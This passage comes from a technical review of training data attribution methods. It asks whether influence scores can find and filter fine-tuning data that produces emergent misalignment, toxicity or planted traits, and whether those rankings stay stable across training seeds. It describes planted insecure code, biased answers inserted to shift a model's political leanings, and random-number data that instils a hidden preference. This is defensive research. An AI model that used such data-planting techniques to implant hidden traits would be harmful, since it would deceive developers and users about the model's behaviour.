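A bigger problem is that the starting model, OLMo, may have already trained on the same documents. Its mid-training data included Tülu 3's instruction data, which OLMo's developers reused in the fine-tuning set. Deleting a document from the fine-tuning set may therefore leave the same document, or a similar one, in the earlier training data. In that case, even a perfect ranking of the 25,000 documents would look useless, because the important examples were in the earlier data.

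### Keeping 5% of OpenAssistant

Kowal and colleagues got a more encouraging result on OpenAssistant, a public set of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. They used an older base model, Qwen2-7B, because the Qwen2.5 base model already followed instructions well, probably due to mid-training. They ranked the English conversations by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, then fine-tuned the model on only those estimated to contribute least.

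| Training data | Evil score (0 to 100) | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, by activation projection | 0.8 | 67 |

A twentieth of the data gave the full gain in instruction following and avoided most of the increase in the evil score.

However, there was very little harm to remove. An average of 2.3 out of 100 could come from one answer in 40 scoring 92 and the rest scoring zero. Fine-tuning raised the score by only 1.8 points, and filtering prevented 1.5 of them. In the planted-data experiments, by contrast, selecting the most harmful insecure code moved the score by about 9 points.

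Some of the improvement may also have come from training on less data. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so even a model trained on a random 5% might have scored below 2.3. That model is the right comparison for the filtered one.

Activation projection gave the best results overall, so influence functions again weren't the best method. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence scores with very small subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better with subsets that included more than 10% of the data.

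The result is compatible with the OLMo experiment. If 5% of the conversations are enough to make a base model follow instructions, the model probably had most of that ability already, so the training is again closer to elicitation than to teaching. The filters also differed greatly in strength. Rosser and Lee's main tests removed at most a quarter of the data, while Kowal and colleagues removed 95% of theirs to train their best model. If many documents teach a trait, a light filter leaves plenty of them in the data.

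### Changing the method for toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions worked poorly for toxic language, another broad trait, and redesigned the method. Most of their experiments concern pretraining, but they also tested fine-tuning.

They first trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They tried using the model's own answers as the query, but too few were toxic, so they used the average gradient of toxic passages from a public benchmark instead. They scored every training example with EK-FAC, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

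They then made four changes. The first was to subtract the average gradient of harmless passages from that of toxic ones, which cancels what the two have in common, such as punctuation and words like "the." Paulo and colleagues' weighting of good and bad answers does much the same thing.

The second change was to score each token separately. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score is the sum of their scores, and many ordinary tokens can outweigh a short toxic passage. Suppose a document has 10 toxic tokens that score 5 each and 990 ordinary tokens that score −0.1 each. The total is 50 − 99 = −49, so the document appears to reduce toxicity.

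Taking the highest-scoring tokens didn't work, because many of them had nothing to do with toxicity. As a third change, Coalson and colleagues therefore ranked the documents, putting first those with many tokens in the top 1% of scores and a high total score for those tokens. They went through the documents in that order, selecting the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors from each, until they had 2% of all tokens.

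The last change was to penalize the selected tokens instead of removing them. The new training loss is

−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Minimizing the first part makes ordinary tokens more probable, as usual, while minimizing the second makes the selected tokens less probable.

The researchers tested each model on thousands of prompts, generating 25 short completions per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic for Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

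| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing text with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Removing text that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human preferences | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity about ninefold but raised perplexity by 19%. Using it to fine-tune already pretrained models raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3. IF-Guide also reduced subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, with the rate for Pythia-1B falling from 56% to 23%.

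The scores can come from a smaller model than the one being trained. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on one GPU. Scoring with Pythia-160M and some other shortcuts took 7.5 hours, and the selected tokens worked about as well for training larger models.

The table doesn't show that influence scores find toxic text better than a classifier does, because IF-Guide trains against the text it selects, while the two filters only remove text. Coalson and colleagues found removal too weak. Penalizing the tokens that the classifier flags would be a fairer comparison.

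Toxicity may also be easier to locate than a persona, since a few words can make a sentence toxic. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B and compared several ways to suppress them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than the other methods, such as changing the reward during training. A liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides is usually a property of the whole answer, so IF-Guide's token scores probably wouldn't help much with such traits.

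### Scoring groups of documents

Influence can also be scored for groups of documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to find which parts of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining data support social reasoning. Because they judged the scores of single documents too noisy for this purpose, they sorted 5.7 million documents into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores within each group. They computed the scores with TrackStar, a different gradient method from EK-FAC.

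Averaging influence scores helps because random errors cancel. If each score has a random error of about 1 and the true average scores of two kinds of document differ by 0.05, the difference is hard to see in single scores. With 10,000 documents per group and independent errors, the error of each average falls to about 0.01, and the difference becomes clear.

The group with the most positive influence on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. It had a strongly negative influence on two tests of factual knowledge. Across all 576 groups, influence scores for SocialIQA correlated at 0.22 or less with influence scores for the three other tests in the study.

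Matlin and colleagues checked the influence scores by unlearning. For each topic, they made the model forget the highest-scoring documents and, separately, random documents from the same topic. Forgetting the highest-scoring documents hurt performance on SocialIQA clearly more than forgetting the random ones. There was weak evidence of the same effect on a test of science and math knowledge, and no significant effect in the expected direction on the other two tests.

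This comparison holds the topic fixed, so it mostly tests the scores for single documents, which the researchers considered too noisy. Testing the map of groups would require comparing high-scoring groups with low-scoring ones. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, so few teams could repeat it for a persona at that scale.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that a broad category of documents can hide opposing effects. If half of a group's documents strengthen a trait and the other half weaken it equally, the group's average influence is zero. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that adding up the scores of individual documents also misestimates the group's combined effect.

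Grouping would still be useful for the OLMo traits because it could show why the rankings failed. Sorting the 25,000 documents into 25 groups of 1,000 and averaging the scores in each group would reduce independent random errors by a factor of about 32. If the group averages differed clearly, noise in the individual scores would be a likely cause of the failure, and one could retrain without the highest-scoring groups. If the averages were still nearly equal, either the documents contribute about equally or the groups mix documents with opposite effects. Regrouping the documents, say by writing style instead of subject, would help distinguish these two explanations.

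## Do the rankings stay the same across training runs?

Averaging scores over groups of documents makes a ranking less noisy, but the ranking still describes only one trained model. Fine-tuning the career model again on the same 5,900 answers with a different random seed would give a different model and a different ranking. If the two rankings had little in common, we would learn little about how the next model will behave by removing the top examples of one.

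No published study seems to report how well influence rankings agree across seeds on emergent misalignment data. The available evidence comes from small image models and from language models with other behaviors. The retraining tests on the career data add some indirect evidence.

### Where the variation comes from

The random seed of a fine-tuning run usually sets the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data. Computing the influence scores later introduces more randomness.

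| Source of variation | Needs a new training run? | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter initialization | Yes | Keep the data order and change the starting numbers |
| Data order | Yes | Keep the starting adapter and reshuffle the data |
| Checkpoint | No | Score a saved copy from earlier in the same run |
| Sampled queries | No | Have the model answer the test questions again |
| Curvature data | No | Fit the EK-FAC factors on a different sample |

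Changing λ, skipping layers or switching methods also reorders the examples, but researchers choose those settings, so they don't vary by accident.

The adapter's random starting values probably matter most when its rank is low. Matrix B starts at zero and matrix A starts at random values, so only B has a nonzero gradient at first. This gradient depends on each activation x only through the product Ax, which has as many entries as the adapter's rank. If two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, multiplying them by a random A typically changes their measured similarity by 0.2 at rank 32 and by 1.1 at rank 1. Averaging over a hundred adapted matrices with independent errors reduces the 0.2 to 0.02, but a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, like Epifano's, has no other matrices to average over. This calculation covers only the start of training, but it suggests that rankings from very small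 adapters need more checking.

Even a tiny change in data order can change an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Perhaps the network learns from whichever image comes first most of what it could have learned from the other.

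The choice of checkpoint is a problem because it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, as Li and colleagues point out. Sampled queries may matter less, since Paulo and colleagues' query worked as well with half the career questions as with all of them.

### Noise or a real difference?

Rankings from two training runs can disagree because the scores are noisy, or because the same example had more effect in one run than in the other. Scoring one model twice, with newly sampled answers and different curvature data each time, can help separate these causes. If the two rankings of that model agree with each other more than they agree with a second model's ranking, noise in the scores doesn't fully explain the disagreement between runs.

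If two rankings from the same model correlate at 0.8, and rankings from two different models correlate at 0.3, then about 20% of the variance in the scores is noise, 50% is specific to the run, and 30% is common to all runs. Sampling more answers reduces only the noise, so it could raise the correlation between models to at most 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Raising it further requires more training runs. This calculation doesn't detect errors that EK-FAC makes every time, because they look the same as real influence.

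Real differences between runs are common in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on standard language tasks over five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from about a quarter of a percentage point on the most stable task to more than four points on the most variable.

The career model's misalignment rate of 45% is based on 440 answers, so its sampling error is at most 2.4 points. If the rate varies much more than that across several seeds, the models themselves differ, and we should expect their influence scores to differ too.

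Whether it matters that rankings differ between runs depends on what the ranking is for. To explain why one particular model started behaving badly, we want the influence specific to that run, and a different ranking from another run doesn't make this one wrong. But we need the part of the influence that all runs share if we want to clean the data before training again.

### Early reports of fragility

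In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. According to Hong and colleagues, Basu's team found that the estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining (deleting one example and training again). The estimates also depended on the network's depth, its regularization and the choice of query. Epifano and colleagues replied that the design of the evaluation caused part of the mismatch.

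K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, then measured how much the scores changed from run to run. They trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and ranked those images by influence on each of 200 test images. The table compares rankings from pairs of models that differed only in initialization or only in data order. Spearman correlation is the correlation between the ranks, and two random rankings would have a top-10% overlap of 10% on average.

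| Method | Spearman, new initialization | Top-10% overlap | Spearman, new data order | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |

The influence functions' rankings from different runs had almost no correlation, yet their top tenths overlapped two to three times as much as expected by chance. This could happen if the same unusual images always got large scores but the signs of those scores changed at random between runs. Suppose the same 200 of the 1,000 images always had the largest scores, positive or negative. In any run, about half of them would have positive scores and make up the top tenth. Two runs would then share about half of their top tenths without agreeing on which images helped and which hurt.

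The results for influence functions may not apply to EK-FAC. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and noticed that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot. With a damping term λ of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.009 leads to division by 0.001, and one of −0.011 leads to division by −0.001. A tiny difference between two runs can therefore flip the sign of a large contribution to the score. This can't happen with EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues.

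The instability of leave-one-out retraining is a different problem, because researchers had been using this method to judge the others. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that noise from initialization and batch composition often hides the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting attribution only where an example consistently influences a prediction across runs, which was rare in their experiments.

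Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy. Suppose deleting an example shifts the measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation across runs. The difference between a single pair of runs would then be almost entirely noise, and it would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to reduce the standard error to half the size of the shift.

In a small network trained to predict concrete strength, the predicted effects of deleting single examples had almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs. The correlation rose as the results were averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. These predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows every step of training, so the experiment shows that the effects are predictable but not that EK-FAC can predict them.

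### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose changing what attribution tries to predict. Training on a dataset D can produce many different models, so any measurement f has a distribution over training runs. Distributional training data attribution aims to predict how that distribution changes when the data changes. They define the influence of an example z as

Δ(distribution of f after training on D, distribution of f after training on D without z)

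where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It can be the difference in means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

To estimate this with influence functions, one trains several models on the full data and computes the score of z in each. To predict a model's measurement without z, one divides its score by N, the number of training examples, and subtracts the result from its measurement. If Δ is the difference in means, the estimate is the average score over all the models, divided by N. Researchers had been averaging scores over runs to reduce noise, and this framework specifies what the average estimates.

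They prove two results about what influence functions estimate. The first links the influence formula to differentiation through a long training run, and it also gave them a reason to use a pseudo-inverse. The second treats training as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which model weights with lower loss are more probable. When nearly all the probability sits at the lowest loss, the influence formula gives the best small shift of the model weights for turning models trained on the full data into models trained with z reweighted. The best shift is the one that gives the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct distribution, for small enough changes in the weight of z.

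This doesn't require a single best set of weights, so it is closer to real training than the original derivation. But the proof assumes the loss on z is the same at all the lowest points, so reweighting z can't make one better than another.

That assumption could fail for a change of persona. Suppose half of all fine-tuning runs end with 10% misaligned answers and half with 80%, and deleting some examples reduces the share of bad runs to a quarter. The average rate would fall from 45% to 27.5%. Those examples could still have influence scores close to zero in each finished model, because small shifts in the weights wouldn't turn a bad run into a good one. Plotting the misalignment rates of a dozen or more seeds would show whether runs split into groups like this.

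The experiments also show that the data with the most effect on the mean doesn't always have the most effect on the variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models to measure how random subsets of the training data changed each one, then ranked the subsets by each effect. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% for the concrete network and 11% for a network that recognizes digits, about as much as expected by chance.

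For the career data, removing some examples might leave the average misalignment rate at 45% but make individual runs much less predictable, which would matter to a developer who trains only one model. Influence functions identified digit images whose removal lowered the variance across runs, but in a broader comparison of methods, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

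### Evidence from language models

Panda and colleagues tested stability on Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a set of ordinary instructions, did the same for abortion, and fine-tuned the model with three seeds. They compared LESS, which averages gradient similarities over many checkpoints, with their own method, f-INE.

f-INE treats influence as a statistical test. It collects gradient similarities from batches with and without an example throughout training, then calculates how easily one could tell the two sets apart. An influence of 2 means that they are as easy to tell apart as two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. This method can pick up an example that matters a lot but only at a few checkpoints, which an average would hide.

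One measure of stability is the standard deviation of an example's scores across the three seeds, divided by the size of its mean score. Averaged over all the data, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. f-INE also placed more than 60% of the planted, biased answers about Biden in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% by chance. So a more stable score can also be better at finding planted data. However, the ratio doesn't measure how similar the rankings were, because it becomes very large for any example with a mean score near zero, even if that example always ranks in the middle.

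In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to continue lists of numbers, using replies that contained only random numbers from 0 to 999. They then used gradients to score how much each number in the replies pushed the model toward naming the elephant as its favorite animal, and trained new models on the same data with some of the numbers excluded from the loss.

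| Numbers excluded from the loss | Answers naming the elephant |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17% |
| Random 27% | About 18% |
| 27% that pushed most against "elephant" | 80% |
| 27% that pushed most toward "elephant" | Near 0% |

Each rate for a fine-tuned model is an average over five seeds, so the effect doesn't come from one unusual run. But Long and Paulo also found that the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. They credit a colleague with the idea of comparing base models with different seeds, so the models they compared probably differ from pretraining onward, which would be a much bigger change than restarting an adapter on the same base model.

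The effect of random numbers on a model's favorite animal must also depend on accidental connections inside the model, since the numbers have nothing to do with elephants. Bad career advice is related in content to a reckless persona, so its influence could be more stable across training runs. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and don't know why the effect occurs.

Their experiment clearly shows that how well the scores work depends on the checkpoint used to compute them. When they computed the scores before any fine-tuning, excluding the numbers that pushed against "elephant" raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%. With scores from the fine-tuned model, the rate reached 50% when they excluded a tenth of the numbers and more than 80% when they excluded larger shares. The earlier scores still worked well for lowering the rate, which fell to 3% or less when they excluded at least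 27% of the numbers.

Differences between runs can also affect tests that use retraining as the reference. In Sindlinger and colleagues' study of facts, the models trained with and without the relevant sentences started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders. The order of the data, rather than the missing sentences, may therefore explain some of the cases where only one model learned a fact.

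For emergent misalignment, the best evidence is indirect. Paulo and colleagues' filtering of the career data worked on average over twelve retrained models. It wouldn't have worked if influence were entirely specific to one run, so some influence must be shared across runs. The result doesn't show how much.

### A test of stability

A direct test for the career model could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune five models on all 5,900 examples, each with a different adapter initialization and data order.
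2. Rank the examples separately for each model, using the same questions, layers and damping rule. Score one of the models a second time with new answers and a different curvature sample, to measure the noise.
3. For each of the ten pairs of models, calculate the Spearman correlation and the overlap between the top tenths.
4. Average the five sets of scores, remove the highest-ranked examples, and retrain with new seeds. Compare the result with random removal.

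If the top tenths of two models' rankings overlap only by chance, the models will share about 59 of their 590 top examples, give or take 14. An overlap of 13% would probably be more than chance, but the two filters would still remove mostly different examples. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 between runs gives an overlap of about 22%, 0.5 gives 32%, and 0.8 gives 56%.

Comparing the top tenth of each run with the bottom tenth of the others also shows whether the runs agree about direction. If they do, this overlap will be well below 10%. If it is as high as the overlap between the top tenths, the rankings agree only about which examples are unusual, not about direction.

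Four runs, combining each of two starting adapters with each of two data orders, are enough to find out whether initialization or data order affects the rankings more. Initialization matters more if the rankings agree better between runs that share an adapter than between runs that share a data order.

The retraining step is necessary because a stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, ranking the answers by length would give the same order in every run. In K and Søgaard's experiments on handwritten letters, the gradient dot product had a correlation of 0.91 across initializations, but it failed to identify poisoned training examples even after they averaged the scores of 20 models.

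Retraining with new seeds matters because some examples may have a large effect only with a particular starting adapter. Reusing that adapter would make the ranking look more useful than it is. Training twelve models on one filtered dataset averages out the randomness of retraining, but not the randomness of the ranking used to filter it. To see how well a typical single-run ranking works, one could filter the original dataset by each of the five rankings and train three models on each filtered version, for 15 runs in total.

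### What averaging gains and costs

Suppose single-run scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3 between runs. The shared part then has a variance of 0.3 and the rest 0.7. Averaging five runs leaves the shared part at 0.3 but reduces the rest to 0.7/5 = 0.14, as long as it is independent between runs. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of five other runs, is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. For k runs with a correlation of r, the formula is

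kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table shows the gain when r is 0.3. The overlaps assume bell curves, and the scoring times use Rosser and Lee's rate of just under four GPU-hours for the career data.

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Top-10% overlap with another average of the same size | GPU-hours for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 22% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 30% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 45% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 57% | 40 |

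Even with ten runs, another ten would replace over 40% of the top tenth.

K and Søgaard's results suggest that the formula is somewhat optimistic. On the digit images, the gradient dot product had an ordinary correlation of 0.76 between single models. The formula predicts 0.98 for averages of 20 models, and they measured 0.96. For leave-one-out retraining, the single-model correlation was 0.24. The formula predicts 0.86 for averages of 20, but they measured only 0.60. Averaging didn't raise the correlation for influence functions at all, perhaps because a few very large scores dominated each average.

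A similar problem could arise if one fine-tuning run produces much larger scores than the others. Converting each run's scores to ranks before averaging prevents this, but the result no longer estimates the average change in the measurement.

Each additional run requires training and scoring another model, including generating and judging 440 more answers. Memory use doesn't increase, because one can process the models one at a time and keep only 5,900 scores from each. Anyone who has already trained several models to measure the misalignment rate can score those instead of training new ones.

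Two runs are a sensible start. If their scores correlate at 0.8, their average already has a reliability of 0.89, and more runs would add little. If they correlate at 0.05, averaging even 20 runs would give a reliability of only 0.51. In that case, it would be better to improve the query or measurement before adding more runs, especially if scoring the same model twice also gives a low correlation.
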